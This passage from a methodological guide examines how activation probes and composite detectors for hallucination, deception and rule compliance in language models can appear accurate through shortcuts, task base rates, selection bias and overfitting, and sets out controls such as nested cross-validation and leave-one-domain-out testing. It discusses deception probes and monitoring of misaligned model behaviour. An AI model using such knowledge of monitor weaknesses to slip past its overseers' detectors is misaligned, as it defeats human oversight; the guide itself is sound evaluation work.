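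The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the value, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary validation can miss the problem. In another test, with an instructed Llama model, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

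The remedy is to collect cases where the candidate labels disagree, such as the last two rows of the table. Even without such cases, a probe doesn't always learn the shortcut. Jayabahu cites earlier probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. These reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out scenarios, so they must have detected more than the wording of the instruction. However, one of the test scenarios was the trading-bot role-play, so the results don't show whether such probes would detect strategic deception.

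### ReDeEP's results by task

Accurate labels can still agree with an irrelevant feature. ReDeEP, the two-signal hallucination detector, is the best-documented example among composites. Its main test collection, RAGTruth, contains three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from retrieved passages
- summarising news articles
- writing a description of a business from structured data ("data-to-text"), where the prompt contains the data in a format called JSON

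Dubanowska and colleagues, at Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw, noticed that ReDeEP's published results pooled the three tasks, and they ran the token version on each task separately. The table shows its AUROC with the share of answers that contained hallucinations:

| Model | Measure | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | hallucination rate | 86% | 52% | 46% | – |
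| | AUROC | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | hallucination rate | 95% | 40% | 31% | – |
| | AUROC | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | hallucination rate | 88% | 52% | 22% | – |
| | AUROC | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

For all three models, the pooled AUROC is well above the AUROC on any single task. This is possible because the pooled AUROC also counts pairs of cases from different tasks.

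Here is an invented example. Task X has 100 answers, of which 80 are hallucinated, and task Y has 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated. A detector gives every answer from X a score of 0.7 and every answer from Y a score of 0.3. It knows nothing about individual answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each task. Pooled, there are 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, which make 10,000 pairs:

| Hallucinated answer from | Sound answer from | Pairs | Counted as correct |
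|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 6,400 |
| X | X | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 (ties count half) |
| Y | Y | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 (ties count half) |
| Y | X | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 8,000/10,000, or 0.80. It comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Random scores would give the same result, on average, as long as every score in X was higher than every score in Y.

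Dubanowska and colleagues tried the equivalent rule on RAGTruth, flagging every data-to-text answer and nothing else. For Llama-2-7B, the rule scored an AUROC of 0.712, compared with the published 0.733 for ReDeEP's token version and 0.746 for its chunk version. The rule's outputs correlated more strongly with the labels (0.449) than the scores from the token version (0.398) or the chunk version (0.420). For Llama-2-13B, the rule scored an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.818 for the token version.

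The published figures for Llama-2-7B also let us estimate how much of ReDeEP's performance came from comparisons between tasks. They imply a test set of 150 answers per task, with 123 hallucinated answers in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarization. Pairing each of the 226 hallucinated answers with each of the 224 others gives 50,624 pairs, of which only 27% compare two answers from the same task. ReDeEP ranked about 55% of these same-task pairs correctly, and about 80% of the pairs from different tasks. If it were mainly detecting hallucinations, the two percentages should be much closer.

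ReDeEP may still detect something within tasks. With so few cases, the approximate 95% intervals for Llama-2-7B are wide, at 0.54 to 0.73 for questions, 0.48 to 0.67 for summaries and 0.27 to 0.52 for data-to-text. ReDeEP probably does better than chance on questions, where the whole interval is above 0.5. The below-chance figure for data-to-text, where only 27 answers were sound, may well be due to sampling error.

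A probe can easily identify the task from the model's activations. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one on the last layer of Llama-2-7B to recognise prompts with JSON data, and it had an AUROC of 1.0 on the test set. A detector fitted on activations could therefore use this shortcut. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses it, although the gap between 55% and 80% suggests that it does.

Knowing that data-to-text answers are risky is useful if the detector will be used on the same mix of tasks. But an operator already knows which task a request belongs to, and can act on that without internal signals.

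### ReDeEP's settings on another dataset

ReDeEP's chance-level result on Dolly, mentioned earlier, comes from an experiment in which Dubanowska and colleagues exchanged its settings between RAGTruth and Dolly in both directions. The AUROCs for Llama-3-8B were:

| Tested on | Settings tuned on RAGTruth | Settings tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

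The settings tuned on Dolly work nearly as well on RAGTruth as RAGTruth's own, even though they use 1 layer instead of 30, but the reverse doesn't hold. A shortcut could explain this asymmetry. If the tasks in RAGTruth are easy to tell apart, many different settings will separate them, so tuning on RAGTruth gives little information about which settings detect hallucinations. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

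Simpler detectors did no better on a new dataset. Logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 on the three RAGTruth tasks, higher than ReDeEP on each. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, it had an AUROC of 0.514. When trained and tested on SQuAD, it had 0.686, so the activations contained some usable information. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because people labelled RAGTruth while another language model judged the SQuAD answers.

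Most of Dubanowska and colleagues' results support their conclusion that every method they tried performs close to chance outside its training data. One exception is SAPLMA, an earlier detector that applies a small neural network to activations, which had an AUROC of 0.65 on data-to-text answers after training on summaries.

### Datasets that give the answer away

Wording can also be a shortcut, especially when the wrong answers in a dataset come from a different process than the right ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of them, the model processes ready-made correct and hallucinated answers instead of writing its own. One of the four is HaluEval, for which ChatGPT generated the answers. On that dataset, a measure of word overlap between texts had an AUROC of 0.98 without using anything from inside the model.

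Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, uses the differences between a model's activations at four of its upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The comparison covers one method and one model, but it is informative because only the source of the answers changed.

The other figures in *PARALLAX* require more caution because the paper contradicts itself in several places. It reports that every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table includes 0.39 and 0.78. It says the word-overlap measure performs at chance on datasets where the model writes freely, but the table gives 0.77 for one of these, HaluBench. DRIFT's AUROC on a medical dataset, MedHallu, is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The word-overlap measure is also an unusual baseline because its formula compares the hallucinated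 answer with the correct one, which a detector in use would not have.

*PARALLAX* includes a test of a composite. Hussain and Kantarcioglu stacked four of their methods with logistic regression and compared the result with the best single method that they considered free of dataset artefacts. The third column below shows the best of the four stacked methods, with no such exclusion:

| Dataset | Single method used for comparison | Best of the four stacked methods | Stacked score |
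|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| RAGTruth | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| HaluBench | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The stacked score does not beat its best member on any dataset. On MedHallu it appears to add 0.43, but that gain comes from one of the four methods, which gets a perfect score there because the answer text is already in the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu recognise this and disregard the gains on the first two datasets, but they count the gain on HaluBench, which disappears when the stacked score is compared with its best member. A single contaminated signal can make a composite look excellent, and fitting the weights will give that signal more weight because it predicts the labels so well.

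### Compliance detectors that don't need the rule

A compliance detector should determine whether a case breaks a particular written rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tests whether such detectors use the rule at all, starting with its own probe. The probe uses a single signal, but few detectors, single or composite, have gone through so many controls.

The main dataset, OmniCompliance, covers 20 areas of regulation and company policy. Each case has a rule, a scenario and a statement of the outcome, such as a fine. The outcome obviously gives away the label, so the audit removed it. This lowered the probe's average AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the scenarios are full of other clues. The audit then ran much simpler methods on the remaining text:

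| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| length of the text | 0.566 |
| random directions, with the same selection procedure | 0.714 |
| word counts | 0.896 |
| a sentiment direction fitted on film reviews | 0.914 |
| best simple baseline in each area | 0.925 |
| the compliance probe | 0.952 |

The probe multiplies the activation by a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, and adds up the results. For the second row of the table, the audit replaced that direction with 200 random ones and ran the same search for the best settings on each. Their average AUROC was 0.714, above the 0.5 one might expect. Compliant and violating texts differ in so many ways that even a random direction picks up some of the difference, and because the search uses the real labels, it favours layers where this happens. The probe's 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.714 rather than 0.5, and it is still far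 better.

The sentiment result is more damaging. A direction fitted on film reviews contains no information about regulation, and it comes within 0.04 of the probe, presumably because violations make for more negative stories. Before the experiments, the audit had set a criterion that the probe must clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas. It did so in 11. An earlier calculation had given 13, partly because a programming error had left out the sentiment baseline. (Taking the best baseline separately in each area is slightly harsh on the probe, since some baselines will come out on top by luck.)

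The audit then refitted the probe on altered cases. The AUROC was 0.955 both without the rule and with a rule from an unrelated area, but it dropped to 0.563 with the rule and no scenario. The probe therefore recognises scenarios that sound like violations, regardless of the rule.

The audit tested directly whether detectors can apply a rule, using cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. In one example, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second version of the rule swaps the limits. The two scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each with $2,500. The retail account breaks the first rule and the institutional account breaks the second, so each rule and each scenario appears once with each label.

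On 200 such sets, word counts had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as intended. The original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54, depending on the model, and the best probe trained on these cases scored 0.67. A language model scored 0.507 when it gave its verdict in one word, but 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The task is therefore solvable, even though the fast detectors failed at it.

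### Position as a hidden signal

A shortcut can also come from the way a signal is calculated. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write captions for images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. These errors are more common late in a caption, so the researchers used an object's position, counted in tokens from the start, as a detector and compared it with seven internal signals on 5,000 images.

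Averaged over six models, position alone had an AUROC of 0.797, position divided by caption length had 0.805, and the best internal signal had 0.813. For one version of LLaVA, no internal signal beat position divided by length, but for Qwen3-VL, the best signal had 0.793 compared with 0.739 for position.

Four of the signals correlated strongly with position. To find out whether they depended on it, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and measured how much its score fell. They then restored the position but not the content, by putting uninformative sentences in place of the originals. By comparing the two, they could estimate how much of the fall was due to position alone:

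| Signal | Share of the fall due to position |
|---|---|
| attention to earlier words of the caption | 98% |
| attention to the image | 93% |
| similarity of the object word to the image and the prompt | 67% |
| similarity of the object word to parts of the image | 20% |

The results for the attention signals make sense because each head's attention adds up to a fixed total. As the caption gets longer, the head spreads that total over more words, so the share on the image tends to shrink. The share of attention on a source document, one of the signals in the earlier three-signal example, probably shrinks the same way as an answer gets longer. A developer can check for this by plotting each signal against position and length before fitting any weights.

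Signals that depend on position stop working when errors no longer come late. Chen and colleagues found a prompt for which these signals fell to nearly random performance. They also report that adding two weaker signals based on output probabilities to an ensemble of stronger ones improved its area under the precision-recall curve by a relative 7.6%. This measure reflects both how many alarms are correct and how many positives the detector catches. The two added signals correlate only weakly with position, so they may well contribute new information. To check that a composite is worth having, though, a developer should compare position alone with position plus the internal signals.

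### Controls to run

Each of the following controls needs the same development-test split as the composite detector, with all rows from one independent unit on the same side.

1. **A metadata rule.** Fit a simple classifier on whatever an operator would know without looking inside the model or at the meaning of the text: the task, the format, the length, the position and which model wrote the answer. Then add the composite score as one more input. The improvement over metadata alone is what the internal signals contribute. If metadata alone performs nearly as well as the composite, the developer should rebalance the data so that every task has a similar base rate, and refit.

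2. **A text-only classifier.** Logistic regression on word counts is usually enough. It is worth running separately on each part of the input, because this shows where the clue is. On SafePyramid, another benchmark in the compliance audit, word counts from the rule alone had an AUROC above 0.90, while word counts from the conversation alone had exactly 0.5. A tie between the text classifier and the composite does not prove that the composite relies on wording. It does mean that the dataset can't show that internal signals are necessary.

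3. **The best single signal.** The developer should choose it on the development data and then test it once, alongside the composite. It should come from all the signals in the composite, including any that look suspicious. As the stacking results in *PARALLAX* show, leaving out a strong member can turn a small loss into an apparent gain.

4. **Permuted labels.** Shuffle the development labels, repeat the entire building procedure, including the choice of layers and heads, and score the real test set. Over many repetitions, the AUROC should average about 0.5. A clearly higher average suggests that test labels have leaked into the procedure, and the real detector should beat nearly all of the shuffled runs. Shuffling only the test labels, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did, is much less informative, because any fixed score will then average about 0.5. A useful variant is to shuffle the test labels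 within each task, which preserves the base rates. In the invented example with tasks X and Y, the pooled AUROC would stay at 0.80, showing that all of it came from the task.

5. **Results for each task.** Report the AUROC, the number of positive and negative cases and an interval for every task. If a single figure is necessary, count only pairs in which both cases come from the same task. For ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B, this gives about 0.55 instead of 0.73.

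## Measuring how far the score has overfitted

Even if a composite detector passes every check for bad labels and shortcuts, part of its score may be due to chance. Optimism is how much better the detector performs on the development data than on new data from the same source. Some of it comes from fitting the weights to chance patterns in the sample. The rest comes from choosing the best of many layers, heads, prompts or signals, because some of them do well by luck. Most developers guard against overfitted weights by scoring the detector on held-out cases, but if they score many candidates on the same held-out cases and report the best score, that score is still too high.

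### How much luck can add

Suppose a signal has nothing to do with the label, and a developer measures it on 20 positive and 20 negative cases. Its AUROC would average 0.5 over many such samples, but in any one sample it will be higher or lower by chance. With $n_1$ positives and $n_2$ negatives, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{41}{4800}} \approx 0.092$$

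Suppose the developer computes a useless signal in each of 32 layers, and the 32 signals are independent. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer will have an average AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.092 = 0.69. If the developer also chooses the direction of each signal, so that an AUROC of 0.31 counts as 0.69, this average rises to about 0.72.

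More candidates make this worse and more data make it better. The table gives the expected AUROC of the best useless signal, with the directions fixed in advance:

| Development data | One signal | Best of 32 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 positives, 20 negatives | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 100 positives, 100 negatives | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 500 positives, 500 negatives | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

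The last column matches the number of attention heads in Llama-2-7B. EnsemHalDet, the ensemble of head and layer detectors, used about 86 examples to choose among 1,320 detectors on its smaller dataset. If the classes were balanced and the detectors were independent and no better than chance, the best would have scored about 0.71.

Signals from real layers are not independent. If every pair of signals has a rank correlation of ρ, the best score's average excess over 0.5 is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The best of 32 then averages 0.64 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.56 when ρ is 0.9. A developer can find the typical best score by chance for the actual set of signals, without guessing the correlation, by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the selection each time.

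Useful signals have the same problem. If 32 independent signals all had a true AUROC of 0.75, each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.08, and the best signal would score about 0.91 on the 40 cases. That signal would be useful, but its score would be about 0.16 too high.

Fitting the weights can inflate the score as much as selecting the signals does. A weighted sum of five useless signals, fitted on the same 40 cases, has an AUROC of about 0.70 on those cases, and a sum of ten has about 0.79. A probe with 4,096 weights can separate the 40 cases perfectly. Equal weights avoid the inflation from fitting, but not the inflation from selecting the signals.

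### Tuning on held-out cases can overfit too

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied the effects of choosing a classifier's settings by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into folds, trains the classifier on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing. Repeatedly adjusting the settings to improve the result can overfit them to these tests, even though each test uses cases that the classifier was not trained on.

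Cawley and Talbot tried this on 1,000 artificial samples of 64 cases each, for which they could compute the true error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout tuning. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning only fitted chance patterns in the sample.

They also compared two versions of a non-linear classifier on 13 standard datasets. One used a single scale setting for all features, and the other used a separate setting for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one if all its settings are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice it was significantly better on only one dataset. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the extra settings improved the cross-validation criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. A developer who tunes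 a layer and a pooling rule for every signal in a composite detector has similar freedom.

A common shortcut is to tune once on all the data, fix the settings, and then cross-validate. Cawley and Talbot compared this with tuning again inside every fold. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. Most of these differences are small, but the classifier had only two settings to tune, and many of the differences are as large as the typical gap between competing methods. As *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, resampling can't measure the effect of a selection step done outside it, because the selection isn't repeated on each resample to show how it would vary.

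This bias also distorts comparisons. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned on the first five splits of each dataset and reused the median settings for all of its splits. The bias differed between classifiers and was largest for the least reliable tuning procedures. A composite usually has more settings than its best single signal, so a leaky test will tend to favour the composite.

### Two versions of a deception-probe paper

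The choice of what to report can matter a lot, as a recent paper shows. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by pairing simple factual statements with honest and dishonest instructions. The usual instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They wrote 16 pairs that each targeted one type of deception, such as white lies, concealment or dishonesty under pressure, and 34 pairs that phrased the general contrast differently. They tested the probes on ten deception datasets.

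The results depend on how one chooses the probe:

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | fixed in advance | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all ten datasets | on held-out samples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | on the test cases themselves | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, presented 0.108 as the improvement from targeted prompts. It stated openly that the researchers ran all the probes on each dataset and reported the best one. The revised version, for the ICML 2026 conference, has the same numbers but calls the 0.108 a post-hoc oracle result, meaning that it depends on already knowing which probe will do best on the test. The relevant figure for a detector that an operator could deploy without labels from the new task is 0.032.

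The first version also emphasised that on every dataset, at least one targeted probe beat the default. This is weak evidence because even if the default and each of the 16 targeted probes were equally likely to come first, the default would lose to at least one of them on 94% of datasets. If the datasets were independent, it would lose on all ten more than half the time.

Luck alone doesn't explain the largest gain, which was on a set of questions where the model had a reason to lie about facts it knew. The AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 on 84 honest and 125 deceptive answers. With that many answers, the best of 16 independent useless probes would exceed 0.5 by only about 0.07. The real probes were correlated (between 0.84 and 0.97 within one group of six), so the excess expected from luck is even smaller. The instruction clearly mattered on these questions, but the default probe ranked the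 answers the wrong way round, and merely reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.626. Without this dataset, the average gain falls from 0.108 to 0.084.

The benefit of matching a prompt to a known threat may lie between 0.032 and 0.108, but neither version measures it. The revision adds a check that splits the test cases in half, but reports only how the probes rank, not how much AUROC the chosen probe gains on the unused half. A direct test would be to choose the instruction from a description of each threat before scoring any probe, and report the result whatever it is.

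An operator who has enough labels from the new task to choose among 16 prompts could instead use them to train an ordinary probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained such probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, and nine of the ten probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993. These probes may rely on shortcuts, but the results show that choosing a prompt is not necessarily the best use of the labels.

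### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation measures both kinds of optimism together by treating selection as part of the building procedure. An inner loop chooses the settings, and an outer loop tests the result on cases that played no part in the choice. For a composite detector, the steps are:

1. Group the rows by independent unit, so that all answers to one request, or all turns of one conversation, stay together in every split below.
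2. Divide the units into five outer folds with similar shares of positives. Set one fold aside.
3. Divide the units in the other four folds into inner folds.
4. For every candidate combination of layers, heads, pooling rule, penalty and signals, fit the whole detector on all but one inner fold and score it on that fold. Fitting includes the means and standard deviations, any compression such as principal component analysis, and the weights of any probes. Rotate through the inner folds and keep the combination with the best average.
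5. Refit the detector with the chosen settings on all four outer folds, and set the threshold using only those folds.
6. Score the outer fold that was set aside, once.
7. Repeat from step 2 with each of the other outer folds, and average the five AUROCs.
8. To build the final detector, run the inner procedure (steps 3 to 5) on all the development data.

Detectors that combine the outputs of probes need extra care in steps 4 and 5. A probe's outputs look far more accurate on its own training cases than on new ones, so combining weights fitted to those outputs would favour whichever probe memorised the most. The developer should train each probe on some of the training units and fit the combining weights using its outputs on the rest.

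The procedure takes less computation than it appears to. With five outer folds, five inner folds, 32 layers and six penalties, step 4 requires 4,800 fits, but each is a small regression. The language model has to process each text only once, since the developer can store its activations.

The five outer folds produce five detectors, which may use different layers. Their scores may not be on the same scale, so it is better to average the five AUROCs than to pool the scores. The average estimates how well the building procedure works on this kind of data, not how well the final detector works. Listing the choices made in each fold is also useful. If the selected layers are far apart, the developer has little reason to think that the layer in the final detector is special.

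Nested cross-validation removes most of the bias but can't make up for a small sample. With 20 positives, 20 negatives and five outer folds, each fold has four positives and four negatives, which gives only 16 positive-negative pairs. Repeating the procedure with different random splits averages out the variation between splits, but it still uses the same 40 cases. Cawley and Talbot cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that the variance of ordinary k-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator, so any interval around the result is approximate.

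### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates optimism by imitating the process of drawing a sample. It allows the developer to use all the development data for the final detector:

1. Build the detector on all the development data and record its AUROC there, say 0.90.
2. Draw units at random with replacement until the new sample has as many units as the original. Some units will appear several times and others not at all.
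3. Repeat the entire building procedure on this sample, including the choice of layers and signals.
4. Score the new detector on the sample and on the original data. The difference is one estimate of optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the AUROC in step 1.

If the rebuilt detectors average 0.93 on their own samples and 0.85 on the original data, the estimated optimism is 0.08 and the corrected AUROC is 0.82.

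Medical statisticians often recommend this method. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues) advises researchers to use all available data for development and validate by resampling, instead of setting part of the data aside. This makes sense for a composite with a few fitted weights on signals that were fixed in advance, but it can fail badly when the composite contains large probes.

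A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on activations that carry no information about the label, shows why. It separates its own training cases perfectly, so its AUROC is 1.0 on the development data and, each time it is rebuilt on a bootstrap sample, 1.0 on that sample. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so the rebuilt probe has already memorised most of the cases when the developer scores it on the original data. If the new cases score between the memorised positives and the memorised negatives, the probe can only misrank pairs in which both cases are new. These make up about 14% of all pairs, and the probe ranks half of them correctly. Its AUROC on the original data is then about 0.93, so the estimated optimism is 0.07 and the "corrected" AUROC is 0.93, although the detector's true AUROC is 0.5.

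Scoring each rebuilt detector only on units left out of its bootstrap sample solves the problem, as does nested cross-validation. The permuted-label control will also reveal it.

### Shrinkage and the size of the development set

Overfitted weights are usually too large, so the detector's probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. A shrinkage factor $S$ corrects this by multiplying every weight by the same number below 1. The developer then resets the bias so that the average prediction matches the base rate again. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, use this approximation for the factor:

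$$S = 1 - \frac{p}{LR}$$

Here $p$ is the number of candidate parameters, and $LR$ is twice the amount by which the signals improve the log-likelihood over a model that predicts the base rate for every case. Useless signals raise $LR$ by about 1 each on average, so $p/LR$ is roughly the share of the improvement that chance alone would produce. With six signals and an $LR$ of 30, $S$ is $1 - 6/30 = 0.8$. If the bias is zero, this shrinkage lowers a case's total log-odds from 2.0 to 1.6 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.83. In a real example from Riley and colleagues, bootstrapping gave a shrinkage factor of 0.903 for a model predicting deaths among 394 dialysis patients with diabetes.

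Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the order of the scores, so this correction leaves the AUROC unchanged and won't improve a detector's poor ranking of cases. It can make the probabilities better calibrated on new cases from the same source. However, it is least reliable when it is most needed. Riley and colleagues point out that a small sample gives an imprecise shrinkage factor, and that a sample that happens to make the model look excellent tends to lead to too little shrinkage.

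They therefore recommend collecting enough data to need little shrinkage in the first place. The required number of cases is

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

where $R^2$ is the Cox-Snell measure of fit that the developer expects on new data, defined as $1 - e^{-LR/n}$. With 20 candidate parameters, an expected $R^2$ of 0.1 and a target of $S = 0.9$, the formula gives 1,698 cases. For a composite on balanced data, an $R^2$ of 0.3 might be realistic, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.82. Three signals would then need 74 cases, 32 signals would need 790, and 1,024 signals would need 25,255.

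The formula gives only one of several minimum sample sizes, and the largest of them applies. For example, estimating a base rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes 385 cases, so 74 cases would not be enough even for three signals.

The parameter count has to include every candidate the developer tried, not just those in the final score. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of appendicitis in children, fitted a three-parameter model to data with 27 positive cases, or nine positives per parameter. But the researchers had chosen one of the three predictors from four ultrasound signs using the same data. Counting all six candidates leaves 4.5 positives per parameter.

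Counting every head is probably too strict for a composite that keeps a few heads out of a thousand, because choosing one signal allows much less overfitting than fitting a free weight for each. If the signals are independent and useless, picking the best of 32 in either direction raises $LR$ by about 6, and picking the best of 1,024 raises it by about 12. Keeping the best three of 1,024 heads would therefore overfit about as much as fitting 30 free weights, for which the formula gives 740 cases instead of the 25,255 it gives for 1,024 weights. This extension is rough, and a developer should check it by simulation, but it estimates the overfitting from selection better than counting three parameters or 1,024.

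Several of the formula's assumptions hold only partly for a composite. The sample size in the formula is the number of independent units, not the number of rows. The formula also assumes logistic regression without a penalty, which may describe the last step of a composite but not the large penalised probes inside it. If the developer trained those probes on the same cases as the last step, their outputs will look more predictive than they are, and the expected $R^2$ will be too high.

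The approximation also gets worse for strong detectors. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated models with ten predictors and AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.90 to find the smallest sample that reliably kept overfitting within set limits. The formula's sample size was close to this at moderate AUROCs but far too small at 0.90, probably because strong predictors almost separate the two classes in a small sample, which pushes the fitted weights towards extreme values. Many published detectors have reported AUROCs above 0.90, so their developers should treat the formula's answer as a minimum. The simulations used independent predictors and no penalty, so they don't give a replacement number for a penalised composite of correlated signals.

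### Learning curves and very few positives

A learning curve shows whether more labels would help. The developer runs nested cross-validation on random subsets of the units, for example a quarter, a half and all of them, and repeats each size several times. If the held-out AUROC is still rising at full size, more data will probably improve the detector. If it has levelled off well below the AUROC on the training cases, a simpler detector may do better. If both have levelled off at a similar low value, the signals are probably limiting the detector, and more labels of the same kind won't help much.

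*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) makes the best case for working with tiny samples. It considers a future in which developers have plenty of examples of normal behaviour but only a few confirmed cases of misalignment. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained 13 kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positives, and compared using an equal number of negatives with using all that were available. The two tasks were to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives, and to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, with 340 negatives.

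The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results for the five best probes, averaged over random samples. The last column is the TPR at a threshold where the FPR is 1%:

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
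| Spam text messages, trained on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, trained on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives clearly help when positives are very scarce, at least on data from the same source. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many synthetic positives, performance declined, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not consistently.

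These results are consistent with the best-of-32 calculation because Tyagi and Heimersheim did not use their few positives for selection. Their probes had thousands of weights, but the researchers fixed one layer per model in advance (for Gemma, an earlier study had already found the best one) and used the same settings throughout their main experiments. The calculation would apply to a developer who used the same ten positives to choose among 32 layers.

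The gains are also measured against balanced training, so they don't show how reliable the probes are in absolute terms. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the study left out emails that the model misjudged when asked. Picking the five best probes by AUROC also adds a little selection bias. The tests cover only single probes, and a composite would need some of the positive examples to fit its combining weights.

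The biggest obstacle for a developer with ten positives is finding out whether the detector works. Tyagi and Heimersheim could train on ten because they had many more for testing. With ten positives and ten negatives, the standard error of a useless signal's AUROC is 0.13. With 1,750 negatives it falls to 0.092, about the same as with 20 of each, and no number of negatives could take it below 0.091. More negatives still help to set an alarm threshold, but only more positives can make the AUROC much more certain. The study is good evidence that a handful of positives can be enough to train a probe, but a developer would need more to show that the probe works.

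### Why resampling cannot test a new domain or model

Nested cross-validation and the bootstrap take all their test cases from the development data. The folds contain similar proportions of the same tasks, prompts and labelling method, so a shortcut that works in four folds will normally work in the fifth. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on RAGTruth that dropped to near chance on SQuAD. Cross-validation within RAGTruth could not have predicted this drop, because RAGTruth contains no information about how SQuAD differs from it.

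If all the activations come from Llama-2-7B, no split of them can show how well the detector works on Qwen. Shrinkage and sample-size formulas have the same limit, because they apply only to new cases from the population that supplied the development data. With enough RAGTruth answers, the optimism would approach zero, but the detector could still perform at chance on SQuAD.

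## Testing on domains the detector has not seen

To test how a detector performs on a new domain, a developer has to leave a whole domain out of the detector's development. Leave-one-domain-out testing does this for each available domain in turn. It works like nested cross-validation, but the outer folds are domains instead of random groups of cases, so a shortcut that works only in the training domains can't help on the test cases.

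### The leave-one-domain-out procedure

Suppose a developer has labelled data from six domains.

1. Merge datasets that share material. A dataset and its translation, for example, count as one domain.
2. Set one domain aside.
3. Repeat the entire building procedure on the other five, from selecting the signals to setting the threshold. To compare candidate settings, leave out one of these five domains at a time. Random folds would favour settings that exploit the differences between the five.
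4. Lock the detector.
5. Score the domain set aside, once. Record the AUROC with an interval, the TPR and FPR at the locked threshold, and the numbers of positive and negative cases.
6. Repeat from step 2 for each of the other domains.
7. Build the final detector on all six domains.

When a developer sets a domain aside for testing, they also set aside its unlabelled texts, so they cannot use that domain's means to rescale the signals. Rescaling may be realistic, since an operator could collect such texts before switching the detector on, but the developer should report results with rescaling separately.

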